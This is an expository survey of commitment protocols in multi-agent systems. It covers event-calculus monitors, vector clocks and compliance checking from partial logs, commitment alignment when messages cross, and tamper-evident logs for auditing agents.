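The group wrote two versions of the reactive event calculus. One is built on SCIFF and has the proofs described above, but becomes slow on long logs. The other is written in plain Prolog, a logic programming language, and is much faster. It adds and deletes stored facts, which Bragaglia and colleagues say makes its formal properties hard to prove. The 2012 paper says the two versions can be proved to give the same outputs for the same inputs, but doesn't include the proof.

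The timings in the 2012 paper are all for the fast version. Chesani and colleagues generated 6,000 events for 200 customers of the car rental agency, under a contract of 15 clauses, and ran the monitor on a laptop. They measured the longest time the monitor took to process a single event, because this limits how quickly events can arrive without a queue forming. They then repeated the test with a larger fleet.

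| Cars | Total time (minutes) | Longest time for one event (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.6 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 15.3 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 57.8 | 2.49 |

Multiplying the number of contract clauses by up to 50 made no significant difference to the program's speed. However, each event takes longer to process than the last because the program never discards anything. By the end of the smallest test, it could handle only about three events a second, which is enough for a small rental agency but not for a large marketplace.

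Chesani and colleagues suggested ignoring events older than some limit but had not tried it. Separate sales rarely affect each other's commitments, so a marketplace could probably also run one monitor per sale and shut that monitor down once nobody in the sale owes anything.

Bragaglia and colleagues tested how the fast version handles events that arrive slightly out of order. They used 10 rules and randomly generated events, each arriving up to 30 places late in one test and up to 60 in another. The program was several orders of magnitude faster than the cached event calculus, even though the cached event calculus has a more sophisticated method for late events. Going back and replaying events takes little computation if the delay is short. In the worst case, an event predates everything else in the log, and the program must recompute the whole run.

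A graphical tool, jREC, draws each commitment's states along a timeline. Chesani, Mello and colleagues describe an early prototype in *A REC-Based Commitment Tracking Tool*. It could take events live or replay a logged run as if it were live, but they had so far tested it only on examples from the literature. In *A Retrospective on the Reactive Event Calculus and Commitment Modeling Language*, Torroni, Chesani and colleagues say that a systematic evaluation of efficiency was still missing and that a lack of benchmarks would make it hard to compare with other systems.

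### Why few people used commitments

Chesani and colleagues admit at the start of their 2012 paper that commitments were still not used in practical applications after more than a decade of research. They blame the available languages and tools. Most languages represented what a debtor owed as a single true-or-false statement, which can't express a fee that depends on the type of car and the length of the rental. Researchers had also paid too little attention to deadlines, particularly at run time. Finally, no monitoring tool matched the definitions of commitments closely enough to guarantee correct and complete reports.

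Later tools deal with much of this. Cupid handles both data and deadlines in ordinary database queries, and Azorus updates an agent's commitments whenever the agent sends or receives a message. Outside the work on commitments, *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (Artikis and colleagues, 2015) presents RTEC, a version of the event calculus for large streams of data. When events arrive late or their source corrects them, RTEC updates its earlier conclusions. It therefore gives up irrevocability to handle imperfect logs, which seems the right trade-off for a marketplace whose members enter their own records.

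The group's 2012 version still has some narrower limitations. It doesn't allow two events at the same instant, because it is unclear what should happen if one fulfils a commitment and the other cancels it. It also can't easily express a recurring commitment, such as opening the gates at 7 every morning.

But better tools may not be enough to get companies to use commitments. Chesani and colleagues call their diagnosis a working hypothesis, and they present no evidence from companies that considered commitments and rejected them. A monitor is useful only if the parties have agreed on what their messages mean and are willing to report every relevant event to it. Competing firms might refuse to do either.

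## Judging another agent from a partial log

Firms that refuse to report to a shared monitor can still judge each other, because each firm's agent keeps a local log of the messages it sends and receives. Venkatraman and Singh worked out what an agent can conclude from such a log in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999). The agent builds a small model of the run from its own messages, writes the protocol's commitments as formulas in temporal logic, and checks whether the model satisfies them.

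Engineers normally use this technique, called model checking, on a program before it runs, with a model of everything the program could do. That is impossible when the program is a competitor's trade secret. Venkatraman and Singh's model covers only what the agents did in one run, so any participant, or an auditor who sees the messages, can build it.

The main example is a fish market. An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder answers Yes or No, or stays silent, which counts as No. If exactly one bidder says Yes, the auctioneer sells to that bidder. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody says Yes and raises it if several do.

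### Vector clocks

To build the model, an agent has to know which events came before which. Vector clocks show this without using the time of day. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for each agent, all starting at 0. Whenever an agent does something, including sending or receiving a message, it adds 1 to its own counter. It attaches the whole list to every message it sends, as a timestamp. An agent that receives a message first raises each of its counters to the value in the message, if that value is higher, then adds 1 to its own.

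One timestamp is earlier than another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. For example, [1,2,0] is earlier than [5,2,2]. But [1,2,0] and [2,0,2] are unordered, because each has a counter higher than the corresponding one in the other. If one event's timestamp is earlier than another's, the first event could have influenced the second, but didn't necessarily do so.

In the run below, bidders B1 and B2 both refuse a price of 50, and B1 then accepts 40. Each column is one agent's local log. The counters are in the order [auctioneer, B1, B2]. Venkatraman and Singh give the timestamps up to B1's Yes, and the last two rows follow from the same rule.

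| Message | Auctioneer's log | B1's log | B2's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1: fish for 50 | Sent [1,0,0] | Received [1,1,0] | |
| m2: fish for 50 | Sent [2,0,0] | | Received [2,0,1] |
| m3: No | Received [3,2,0] | Sent [1,2,0] | |
| m4: No | Received [4,2,2] | | Sent [2,0,2] |
| m5: fish for 40 | Sent [5,2,2] | Received [5,3,2] | |
| m6: fish for 40 | Sent [6,2,2] | | Received [6,2,3] |
| m7: Yes | Received [7,4,2] | Sent [5,4,2] | |
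| Fish | Sent [8,4,2] | Received [8,5,2] | |
| Money | Received [9,6,2] | Sent [8,6,2] | |

The auctioneer's log contains all nine messages, B1's contains six and B2's contains three. Each log also has the sender's timestamp for every message received. The auctioneer received B1's refusal first, but the bidders sent their refusals at [1,2,0] and [2,0,2], so the auctioneer's model does not determine which of them answered first.

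B1 can learn a little about B2 from the counters. When the offer of 40 arrives with the timestamp [5,2,2], the last counter shows that B2 has done two things. B1 can guess that B2 received an offer and answered it, but the counter doesn't show what B2 answered.

Many distributed systems use vector clocks to hold back messages that arrive too early. Venkatraman and Singh let messages arrive in any order and use the clocks only to put each message in the right place in the model.

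### Metacommitments

The paper uses the four-place notation C(x, y, G, p) from Singh's ontology. Here the group G is the fish market, FM. Venkatraman and Singh write the condition p in a version of Computation Tree Logic, in which time can branch into several possible futures:

- **AG q**: q holds at every moment of every possible future.
- **AF q**: every possible future eventually reaches a moment at which q holds.
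- **EF q**: at least one possible future reaches such a moment.

A base-level commitment refers to no other commitment. For example, C(B1, auctioneer, FM, AF money) commits B1 to pay eventually. A metacommitment is a commitment about commitments. When B1 says Yes, it creates this one:

C(B1, auctioneer, FM, AG[fish → AF create(B1, C(B1, auctioneer, FM, AF money))])

B1 has a metacommitment that whenever the auctioneer delivers the fish, B1 will eventually take on a base-level commitment to pay. The auctioneer's offer creates a similar metacommitment to B1, which requires the auctioneer to commit to delivering the fish if B1 bids. Delivery and payment discharge the base-level commitments. A No does not affect any commitment.

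The protocol also has metacommitments that require the market to release an agent from a commitment. The market must release the auctioneer from delivering if two or more bidders say Yes, and the bidder from paying if the fish are spoiled. Venkatraman and Singh suggest that, in practice, a designer could make the creditor responsible for these releases.

No metacommitment requires the auctioneer to lower the price after two refusals. It could raise the price or leave the auction, and no one could prove a violation from any log.

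In general, a metacommitment has this form:

C(x, y, G, AG[r → AF create(x, C(x, y, G, AF u))])

A metacommitment serves the same purpose as the conditional commitment C(x, y, r, u), and the base-level commitment inside it corresponds to C(x, y, true, u). The main difference is that when r comes to hold, a conditional commitment is detached automatically, but under a metacommitment the debtor must create the unconditional commitment itself. An auctioneer under a metacommitment can therefore be at fault either by never committing to deliver or by committing and not delivering.

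The formula also has no identifiers, so a single later commitment to deliver fish could satisfy it for two successive bids. It has no deadline either, so an unfinished log can't prove a violation. If an agent runs the check before the auctioneer has delivered the fish, the formula fails even though the auctioneer may still deliver it. The result is therefore conclusive only once the run is over. Venkatraman and Singh's local models each finish with a state marked "end", but the paper has no rule for deciding when a run has reached it.

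A later paper, Singh's *Commitments for Business Processes* (2002), shortens the merchant's promise in NetBill to Cm(accept ⇒ goods), where m is the merchant, the debtor. This notation still builds a conditional promise from an unconditional commitment and an implication. According to Singh, making the conditional form basic, as in C(x, y, r, u), removes the need for a special implication operator.

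### Delegation and assignment

An agent can judge a commitment from its own log only if the relevant messages reach it. Venkatraman and Singh therefore specify which messages each operation requires. Creating, discharging or cancelling a commitment takes one message from the debtor to the creditor. Releasing the debtor also takes one message, from the creditor or the group.

Delegation and assignment involve a third agent, so they require more messages. Suppose a customer owes a merchant money and delegates the payment to its bank. The customer must tell both the bank and the merchant. If it told only the bank, the merchant's log would still show the customer as the debtor. The merchant could not match a payment from the bank to any debt in its log, and it would blame the customer if the bank failed to pay.

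A merchant that assigns a customer's debt to a finance company must likewise tell both of them, so that the customer knows whom to pay and the company knows whom to expect payment from. If the customer pays the merchant before the merchant's message arrives, the merchant must forward the payment to the finance company, which brings the total to three messages. Without the third message, the company's log would show an unpaid debt even though the customer had paid.

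Under the delegation pattern, the bank is told of the delegation but does not have to agree to it. Yolum and Singh's definition of delegation has the same flaw, but it matters more here because the merchant could use its log to find the bank in violation of a commitment the bank never accepted. In Venkatraman and Singh's 1998 technical report, an earlier version of the paper with the same title, the new debtor performs the delegation and the old debtor also takes part. That rule seems better because the bank would have to act before it owed anything.

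### The five theorems

The model that an agent checks has one state for each message, ordered by timestamp, and each state records what the message did to commitments. Venkatraman and Singh call this a quasimodel. In an ordinary model of branching time, the branches are alternative futures. In a quasimodel they are messages that all occurred but that the timestamps leave unordered. The paper proves five theorems about it:

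1. The creditor of a commitment sees both the message that creates it and the message that resolves it, whether by discharge, cancellation, release, delegation or assignment.
2. The message that creates a commitment has an earlier timestamp than the message that finally ends it, even if the commitment changes hands in between.
3. Checking the quasimodel gives the same verdict as checking every order in which the messages could have occurred.
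4. An agent that checks only the messages it sent or received gets the same verdict as an observer who checks them all, provided that the agent sees every commitment the formula mentions.
5. A group of agents that pool their logs also gets that verdict, provided that the group as a whole sees every commitment the formula mentions.

The first two theorems follow from the message patterns. The creditor sends or receives a message in every pattern, so it sees both the beginning and the end. In the bank example, the customer creates the debt before it delegates the payment, and the bank receives the delegation before it pays. Timestamps increase with each step, so the payment must be later than the creation of the debt.

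The third theorem saves a great deal of computation. In the fish-market run, B1's refusal has no fixed order relative to the first offer to B2 or B2's refusal, and B1's Yes has no fixed order relative to the second offer to B2. The agents could therefore have sent the nine messages in six orders, and an ordinary model would have to include all six. With ten bidders, a single round of offers and answers has 20 messages and more than 650 million possible orders.

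By the second theorem, a commitment's creation comes before its end in all of these orders. So rearranging unrelated messages can't change whether the debtor kept the commitment, and the quasimodel needs only 20 states plus a starting one.

Venkatraman and Singh replace AF with EF in the formulas so that an agent can check them on a quasimodel. EF requires only one path to reach the event in question. In the run above, one path goes from the offer made to B1, through the offer made to B2, to the delivery, without passing through B1's Yes. A formula with AF would fail here even though B1 did say Yes, because AF requires every path to reach it.

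The last two theorems hold because leaving out messages about other commitments doesn't affect the verdict on the commitment being checked. All five proofs are very short and mostly rely on the message patterns or the second theorem. The paper reports no experiments.

The condition in the fourth theorem is easy to overlook. A creditor can't always determine whether the debtor violated a commitment, though Singh says in the 2002 slides that it always can. The first theorem covers only the messages that create and resolve a commitment, so it doesn't ensure that the creditor sees the events on which the commitment depends. In the bank protocol discussed earlier, the customer is the creditor of the merchant's commitment to ship but never sees the transfer that makes the shipment due.

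An agent can also delete resolved commitments from its model, which avoids the slowdown seen in Chesani and colleagues' monitor on long logs. An agent that may later have to defend itself should still keep the original messages, even if it no longer needs them for checking.

### Who can convict whom

Suppose B1 says Yes to 40, receives the fish and never pays. The auctioneer's log contains the offer, the Yes and the delivery, but no payment. The auctioneer is the creditor of B1's commitment and has seen every message that affects that commitment, so it can establish the violation from its own log alone once the run is over.

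This verdict assumes that the fish were good. If they were spoiled, the protocol requires a release, but no message in the protocol reports the state of the fish. An auctioneer that sold spoiled fish and sent no release would have the same log as an honest one.

Suppose B1 says Yes to 40 and receives nothing in reply. Its log ends with the offer and its own Yes. The auctioneer has violated its commitment if B2 refused, but not if B2 also said Yes, because the auctioneer was then entitled to a release. B1's log is the same in both cases, so B1 cannot use it to prove a violation.

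A further message from the auctioneer might not help. Suppose B2 answers the second offer, and the auctioneer then quotes B1 a new price in a message timestamped [9,4,4]. B1 could see that B2's counter had risen from 2 to 4. The two new events would be B2's receipt of the offer and its answer, but B1 still couldn't tell whether the answer was Yes.

The bidders can settle the question by pooling their logs.

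| Complaint | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B1 took the fish and did not pay | Auctioneer's log | B1 violated its commitment |
| B1 said Yes and got no fish | B1's log | Undecided |
| B1 said Yes and got no fish | Both bidders' logs, in which B2 refused or stayed silent | The auctioneer violated its commitment |
| B1 said Yes and got no fish | Both bidders' logs, in which B2 also said Yes | No violation |

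With more bidders, all of them would have to take part, since any one might have said Yes. In a traditional fish market, where everybody shouts, anyone present hears every bid and can judge the auctioneer without asking for other people's records. Private messages give the auctioneer an advantage, because it sees all the bids while each bidder sees only its own. Baldoni and colleagues propose a test of who can observe which events, which a designer could use to find this imbalance before the market opens.

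Pooling logs works only if the bidders tell the truth. If B2 sent a Yes and then deletes it from its log, the pooled record makes an innocent auctioneer look guilty. B2 could also protect a guilty auctioneer by adding a Yes that it never sent.

### Sending facts along with the clock

Attaching more than counters to each message can also fill the gap. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), groups of language-model agents work on a shared task, and each message carries a vector clock, the latest known values of selected variables, and the results of selected conditions for each agent. In the fish market, the auctioneer's next message to B1 would then include B2's latest known answer.

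Bollig's example is a team of agents that reviews changes to software. One agent tests a proposed change, another looks for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge only if the tests have passed for this version of the change and it knows of no later failure. A similar condition applies to security. Suppose the tests pass, the committer learns of this, and the tester then finds a fault. If the committer decides while the message reporting the fault is still in transit, it merges the change.

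In a single log ordered by sending time, the failure appears before the merge, so the committer seems to have ignored it. The committer's own log shows that it acted correctly on the information it had. Anyone judging such a decision should therefore use the information that had reached the agent when it decided.

Bollig proves that each agent's local evaluation of a condition matches the condition's formal definition, and Lean, a proof checker, verified the core of the argument. For the software team, the extra work takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the extra data per message grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. This overhead is small compared with that of running a language model.

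The method suits a team better than a market. Bollig's agents all run programs that the system derives from one shared workflow, so none of them has a reason to misreport another's state. In the fish market, B1 would learn of B2's answer from the auctioneer, who may have a reason to misreport it because the auctioneer is the agent B1 wants to judge.

### Why one run can refute but not confirm

If B1 takes the fish and never pays, the run proves that B1 does not always follow the protocol, but a run in which B1 pays doesn't prove that it always will. Venkatraman and Singh conclude that their method can show that an agent's construction is incorrect but never that it is correct.

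A protocol applies to every run in which an agent might take part, but a log covers only one. B1's program might pay for a bucket at 40 and default at 400. An auctioneer might honour its prices for months and then go back on one when bad weather makes fish scarce. A thousand sales without a violation are a good reason to trust an agent, but they cover only the conditions that have arisen. Somebody would have to examine the agent's program to rule out a violation in every possible run.

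A log with every relevant message can confirm that an agent complied in that run. A marketplace could therefore report that a merchant has completed 5,000 sales without a violation, but it could not use those logs to certify that the merchant will always comply.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The method assumes that the network delivers every message, that agents timestamp their messages honestly, and that they follow the basic order of the protocol.

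When messages are lost, an agent that complied can be judged to have violated its commitments. If B1 pays and the payment message never arrives, B1 appears from the auctioneer's log to have defaulted. If B1's Yes never arrives, the auctioneer doesn't know it has a buyer, but the bidders' pooled logs make it look as if the auctioneer ignored the only bid. Venkatraman and Singh suggest that a larger model could help by tracking what each agent knew at each stage, but they do not develop one.

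Dishonest timestamps are harder to deal with. In *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025) prove that when messages can take any length of time, a single process that deviates arbitrarily from the rules makes it impossible to determine reliably which events happened before which. When each message goes to a single agent, as in the fish-market run, the process can hide real connections between events and create false ones. Cryptography doesn't stop it from hiding connections.

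Misra and Kshemkalyani also show, more encouragingly, that if a chain of messages connects two events and passes only through processes that follow the rules, the others can detect the connection. This holds for messages to one recipient or to everybody, and with cryptography it also holds for messages to a chosen group. The result helps honest agents track each other, but it doesn't cover events at the misbehaving process, which is often the one being judged.

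The auctioneer can still trust its own log. It knows that it received a Yes, sent the fish and received no money, whatever timestamps B1 attached. But it will have difficulty convincing anyone else, because it could have invented the whole record. Venkatraman and Singh expect that the market might ask for certified logs before penalizing anyone. Tamper-evident logs, discussed later, serve this purpose.

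Venkatraman and Singh's remaining assumption is that a proxy between each agent and the network enforces the skeleton of the agent's role, a rough description of what the role may send and when. Without the proxy, a bidder could say Yes before the auctioneer had named a price, and nobody could tell what the bidder had committed to pay. An agent could also leave out part of a message pattern. If a customer delegates a payment and doesn't tell the merchant, the merchant doesn't see the message that resolves the customer's commitment, and the first theorem fails.

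Venkatraman and Singh do not specify who would run the proxies. If each owner runs its own, a dishonest owner can switch off its proxy. If the marketplace runs them all, every message passes through its software, so it could keep a complete log itself, and the agents would have much less need to judge each other from partial ones.

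## When two agents' logs imply different commitments

Two agents can keep accurate, complete logs of the same messages and still disagree about what one owes the other. Messages take time to arrive, so two of them can cross in transit. The two logs then list the same messages in different orders, and the order can change which commitments a log implies. Vector clocks or pooled logs can show that two messages crossed, but not which of them should count.

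### Alice, Bob and a book for $12

*Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) gives the example of Alice, a merchant who offers Bob a book for $12. The offer creates the commitment C(Alice, Bob, pay, deliver). Bob can release Alice by rejecting the commitment, and Alice can cancel it.

In the first case, Alice sends her offer a second time while Bob's rejection of the first is still in transit.

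| Step | Alice's log | Bob's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the offer | Receives the offer |
| 2 | Sends the offer again | Sends a rejection |
| 3 | Receives the rejection | Receives the second offer |
| Conclusion | No offer remains | The book is on offer for $12 |

Alice's last entry is a release and Bob's is a creation, so Bob expects a book for $12 and Alice does not think she has promised one. Bob cannot correct this from his own log. If Alice had received the rejection and then decided to try again, Bob's log would have the same three entries in the same order, and he would be right to think the offer was open.

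In the second case, Bob pays while Alice is cancelling.

| Step | Alice's log | Bob's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the offer | Receives the offer |
| 2 | Sends a cancellation | Sends $12 |
| 3 | Receives $12 | Receives the cancellation |
| Conclusion | Nothing is owed | Alice owes the book |

When Bob's payment reaches Alice, she has no commitment left for it to detach. Bob infers that she is now unconditionally committed, because his payment detached the commitment before he heard of any cancellation. Cancelling the original conditional offer does not affect the unconditional commitment he infers.

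### Why alignment is one-sided

Two agents are aligned if, whenever the creditor infers a commitment from its log, the debtor infers it too. For a commitment C(x, y, r, u), this means:

y's log implies C(x, y, r, u) ⇒ x's log implies C(x, y, r, u)

Both cases above fail this test because Bob infers a commitment that Alice does not. If Alice thought she owed Bob a book and Bob expected nothing, the case would pass. Chopra and Singh (2008), in *Constitutive Interoperability*, call such unexpected commitments harmless. Nobody is relying on a promise that Alice doesn't know she made, though the debtor may still lose out. For example, Alice might turn away another buyer because she is keeping a copy for Bob while his rejection is in transit.

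The 2008 paper deals with another cause of misalignment: agents giving the same message different meanings. Suppose a merchant sells certain goods only to adults. The customer thinks paying by card also proves age, but the merchant requires a date of birth as well. After paying, the customer expects the goods but the merchant doesn't think it owes them, so the two are misaligned. If instead the merchant accepts a card as proof of age and the customer thinks a date of birth is also needed, the merchant will recognise that it owes the goods before the customer expects them, which counts as aligned.

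A program can find such mismatches before the agents exchange any messages, by comparing the meanings in their specifications. Chopra and Singh prove that their procedure for this is correct for two agents, but it does not cover cancellation or release. Comparing meanings also doesn't help Alice and Bob, who already agree on what every message means.

### The 2009 rules

Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, change the effects of messages to reduce the damage when they cross. Their rules depend on which of two commitments is stronger. C(r, u) is at least as strong as C(s, v) if s implies r and u implies v, meaning that it requires no more of the creditor and promises at least as much in return. Two books for $12 is a stronger offer than one book for $12, and so is one book for either $12 or a coupon.

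There are five rules:

- **Repeated creation.** A message creating a commitment has no effect if that commitment, or a stronger one, has held before.
- **Removal.** A cancellation or release removes the commitment it names and all weaker ones. If a strictly stronger commitment still holds, it removes nothing.
- **Early removal.** An agent that sees a cancellation or release treats the commitment as having already held, so a creation message that arrives later has no effect.
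- **Notification.** A creditor must tell the debtor when the antecedent comes to hold, and a debtor must tell the creditor when the consequent does.
- **Priority.** For each commitment, the protocol states whether detachment or cancellation wins if the two cross.

The first two rules settle the case of the repeated offer. Bob's rejection releases Alice when it arrives, and Bob ignores her second offer because he has seen it before, so neither infers a commitment. The third rule covers a rejection that arrives before even the first offer, which can happen when several agents are involved. Chopra and Singh compare this to receiving a group reply to an email before the email itself.

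Since Bob can't tell a repeated offer from a renewed one, he ignores both. To renew an offer, Alice has to put a new identifier in its terms or improve the deal. Offering two books for $12 also revives the offer of one book, because the better offer includes it. Bob then has to reject the whole two-book offer, since rejecting one of the books has no effect.

The notification rule, like the forwarded payment details in the earlier escrow example, lets an agent learn about an event it could not see.

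When Bob's payment and Alice's cancellation cross in transit, giving one of them priority resolves the conflict with one extra message. If payment has priority, Alice must send Bob a new, unconditional commitment to deliver the book when his money arrives. If cancellation has priority, Bob must release Alice when her cancellation arrives. Chopra and Singh see no general reason to favour either side, so they leave the choice to the protocol.

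They prove that any number of agents who follow these rules are aligned whenever no message is in transit and every agent has sent all the messages that the rules require of it. The network must also deliver every message, and deliver messages from one agent to another in the order they were sent.

### Where the 2009 rules fail

Chopra and Singh later found that these rules let one purchase interfere with another. Suppose Alice also offers Bob a second book for $15. Bob pays for both books, but his payment crosses in transit with Alice's cancellation of the second offer. Bob infers two unconditional commitments, which together imply a single commitment to deliver both books that is stronger than either one.

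If cancellation has priority, Bob has to release Alice from delivering the second book. But a release has no effect while a stronger commitment holds, so he must release her from the combined commitment, which also releases her from delivering the first book, even though she never cancelled it and Bob has paid for it. If Bob were waiting for a million paid orders, he would have to give them all up to settle a dispute about one. Identifiers in the terms don't prevent this, because Bob can still combine two deliveries with different identifiers into one commitment.

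The rules also fail if messages arrive out of order. For example, Alice might offer one book for $12, cancel, and then offer a different book for $12. If the cancellation reaches Bob last, he has already combined the two offers into a stronger one and ignores the cancellation. He expects both books for a single payment of $12, while Alice is committed only to the second. Networks can enforce the order by holding back messages that arrive early, but this adds delay, which matters in finance, and uses memory that small devices may lack.

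The remaining weakness is that the 2009 proof guarantees nothing unless there is a moment with no messages in transit, and a busy marketplace may never have one.

### Transactions

The 2015 version groups commitments into transactions. Every condition includes a transaction number, and all the conditions in a commitment must have the same number:

C(Alice, Bob, paid(15, $12), delivered(15, book))

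This commitment belongs to transaction 15, which may also contain other commitments. In an unconditional commitment, "true" replaces the antecedent and also includes the transaction number. Bob can therefore no longer combine commitments from different purchases.

A cancellation or release now applies to a whole transaction. An agent that sends or receives one records the transaction as removed, drops all of the transaction's commitments, and ignores any later attempt to create a commitment with that transaction number. No commitment remains whether the offer or the cancellation arrives first, so the method works without ordered delivery. To commit again after cancelling, an agent has to start a new transaction.

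Payments and deliveries could still make the two logs imply different commitments if they overtook an offer in the same transaction. Chopra and Singh therefore forbid an agent to create further commitments in a transaction once it knows that any condition in that transaction has been met. Alice has to make all her commitments about a purchase before she learns of the first payment or delivery.

The new rules need no priorities, and alignment is checked one commitment at a time, so Alice and Bob can be aligned about the first book while a cancellation of the second is still in transit.

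### What the proofs cover

The first two of the 2015 paper's three theorems concern a property called completeness. The agents' logs are complete for a commitment if, whenever the debtor does not infer it, the creditor either does not infer it or knows that it has been discharged or removed. Chopra and Singh prove that logs are complete for a commitment exactly when they are aligned on it. This adds little, because a creditor that knows a commitment has been discharged or removed does not infer it, so completeness only restates alignment from the debtor's side.

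The third theorem, the most important, states that two misaligned agents will reach alignment on the strongest commitment in dispute unless one of them infers a still stronger one. It assumes that every message eventually arrives, in any order, and that agents send all the notifications the rules require. The theorem sets no limit on how long alignment takes, and its proof is only a sketch.

Neither version covers deadlines. If Alice must ship within five days of a payment, a notice that arrives on day six restores alignment too late for her to meet the deadline.

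### The crossed payment under both sets of rules

The two versions settle the crossed payment as follows.

| Rules | Extra message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, payment has priority | Alice commits unconditionally to deliver | Alice owes the book |
| 2009, cancellation has priority | Bob releases Alice | Alice owes nothing |
| 2015 | None | Alice owes nothing |

The 2015 rules require one fewer message because they need only the offer, the payment and the cancellation. Once the cancellation arrives, Bob's log shows the transaction as removed, as Alice's log already does. Chopra and Singh correctly conclude that the two are aligned, but Bob has paid $12 and Alice owes him neither a book nor a refund. Giving cancellation priority under the 2009 rules has the same result, but those rules also let the parties choose the other priority.

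A refund promise is hard to add to the 2015 version. If the promise refers to the payment in transaction 15, all its conditions must be numbered 15, so the cancellation removes it along with the promise to deliver. Alice could promise a refund in a new transaction once the money arrives, but no rule requires it. A marketplace that used this method would probably need a separate rule about refunds, or a ban on cancelling an offer before a stated time.

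Alice and Bob may still disagree about whether she violated the commitment. In the life cycle described earlier, cancelling a conditional commitment is allowed, but cancelling a detached one is a violation. Alice's log records the cancellation before the payment that detaches the commitment, and Bob's records it after. Alignment in both papers covers only commitments that still hold, so it doesn't resolve this disagreement. King and colleagues extend alignment to violated commitments, but in their model commitments cannot be cancelled.

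The two versions also limit cancellation differently. Under the 2009 rules, Alice can cancel one commitment and keep another, unless a stronger commitment prevents it. If payment has priority, she may also cancel too late. Under the 2015 rules, her cancellation always works, even after she has been paid, but it removes the whole transaction. If she offers two books at a joint price and one goes out of stock, she has to cancel both. She could avoid this by putting each book in its own transaction, but then she couldn't offer a joint price, because one commitment can't refer to two transactions. Bob has the same problem if he wants only one of the books.

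### If one party withholds a message

The notifications add little overhead in a simple sale, because when Bob pays Alice directly, she learns from the payment that the commitment is detached. Extra messages are necessary when the information comes from someone else, such as a bank or a courier, and an agent with several debtors must notify each of them. According to Chopra and Singh, Kafalı and colleagues regard these notifications as overhead. Chopra and Singh reply that agents with incomplete information cannot reason correctly without the notifications, and suggest attaching them to other messages to reduce the overhead.

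Agents usually have a reason to send these notices. Bob will tell Alice that he has paid because he wants his book, and Alice will tell Bob that the book has arrived because she wants to be free of her commitment. But the extra message under the 2009 priority rule works against its sender. Either Alice has to bind herself again after cancelling, or Bob has to give up a book he has paid for. Without that message, they stay misaligned. The 2015 rules remove the message that an agent has most reason to withhold, which seems a bigger advantage than sending fewer messages.

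Giving one message priority also lets an agent cheat. If payment has priority, Bob can wait for the cancellation, pay anyway, and act as though the two messages had crossed. Alice's log is the same whether or not they did. If cancellation has priority, Alice can cancel after receiving the payment and claim that the messages crossed. Chopra and Singh treat this as a question of trust and leave it aside.

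Withholding a notice can still cause misalignment, both under the 2015 rules and with the messages that Tosca adds. Suppose Bob pays through a bank and neither he nor the bank tells Alice. Bob infers that she owes him the book, while Alice is still waiting for payment. Staying silent normally delays Bob's own book, but he might gain from it if late delivery entitled him to compensation.

Another approach is to find the cause after something has gone wrong. Kafali, Chesani and Torroni (2010), in *What Happened to My Commitment?*, give an algorithm that agents can use to diagnose misaligned commitments with deadlines, and a policy for realigning them. Kafali and Torroni (2012), in *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions*, separate two explanations for a failed delivery. Either the merchant and the customer have different views of the commitment (misalignment), or they have the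 same view and the merchant still doesn't deliver (misbehavior). Checking this before blaming anyone is sensible, though an agent that has misbehaved has a reason to claim it understood the commitment differently.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* describes a mechanism for language-model agents that avoids much of the problem by putting one agent in charge of the record. Each agreement has a version number, and a message about an old version returns an error that identifies the current one. If the creditor revises a task while the debtor's acceptance is in transit, the acceptance fails, so the debtor is not bound to terms it hasn't seen. As with transactions, the order of messages matters only within a single agreement.

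Only the creditor, the agent that delegated the task, can update the commitment's state. Any change to the terms also needs both agents' agreement. In 2009, Chopra and Singh rejected schemes that make an agent wait for another's approval before changing its own commitments, because a debtor could then neither cancel nor discharge a commitment by itself. The new mechanism has this limitation. If Alice were the debtor under these rules, she could not cancel at all, and if Bob never recorded her delivery, she would still owe him the book.

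## Evidence, responsibility and harm that breaks no commitment

If Bob pays for a book and Alice never delivers it, a query on his log will show the violation once the deadline passes. But to get his money back, he has to persuade someone else that his log is genuine, find out what went wrong, and establish who must correct it.

### What a signed log proves

The owner of an ordinary log can edit it. Two cryptographic techniques make editing detectable. One is the digital signature, in which the sender uses a private key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If Alice signs her offer, Bob can show it to the marketplace, and she can't credibly deny sending it or claim that the price was $15 unless someone may have stolen her key.

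A hash chain protects the log as a whole. A hash function H turns any record into a short fingerprint that is practically unique, and each fingerprint in the chain also covers the one before:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the record being added, h_{i−1} is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two. Changing or deleting a record changes every later fingerprint. But the owner could recompute the whole chain after an edit, so somebody else has to hold a recent fingerprint to compare it against. The owner can arrange this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside service, which timestamps it.

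In the fish market described earlier, if bidders sign their messages, the auctioneer can produce a Yes that bidder B2 sent and later deleted from its log. Signatures don't stop B2 from inventing a Yes to protect a guilty auctioneer, because B2 can sign the invented message too. If an outside party timestamped B2's log soon after the auction, B2 couldn't add the message later.

Neither technique shows that the contents of a record are true. A merchant can sign a notice saying it shipped goods on day 12 when it shipped nothing. The signature proves only that the merchant made the claim, which is still useful if the protocol treats a false claim as a violation.

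A signed log can also be incomplete, since an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. A missing delivery record therefore doesn't prove that delivery failed. Bob can prove the offer with Alice's signature and the payment with his bank's, but he has no signed record that the book didn't arrive. The practical solution is probably to make the debtor prove that it discharged its commitment, for example with a receipt signed by the creditor.

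### Auditable Agents and its tests

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rank logs by level of protection, from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed logs that outsiders can verify. They argue that an auditor of language-model agents must also establish what the agent did and in what context, whether it complied with the rules, and who was responsible.

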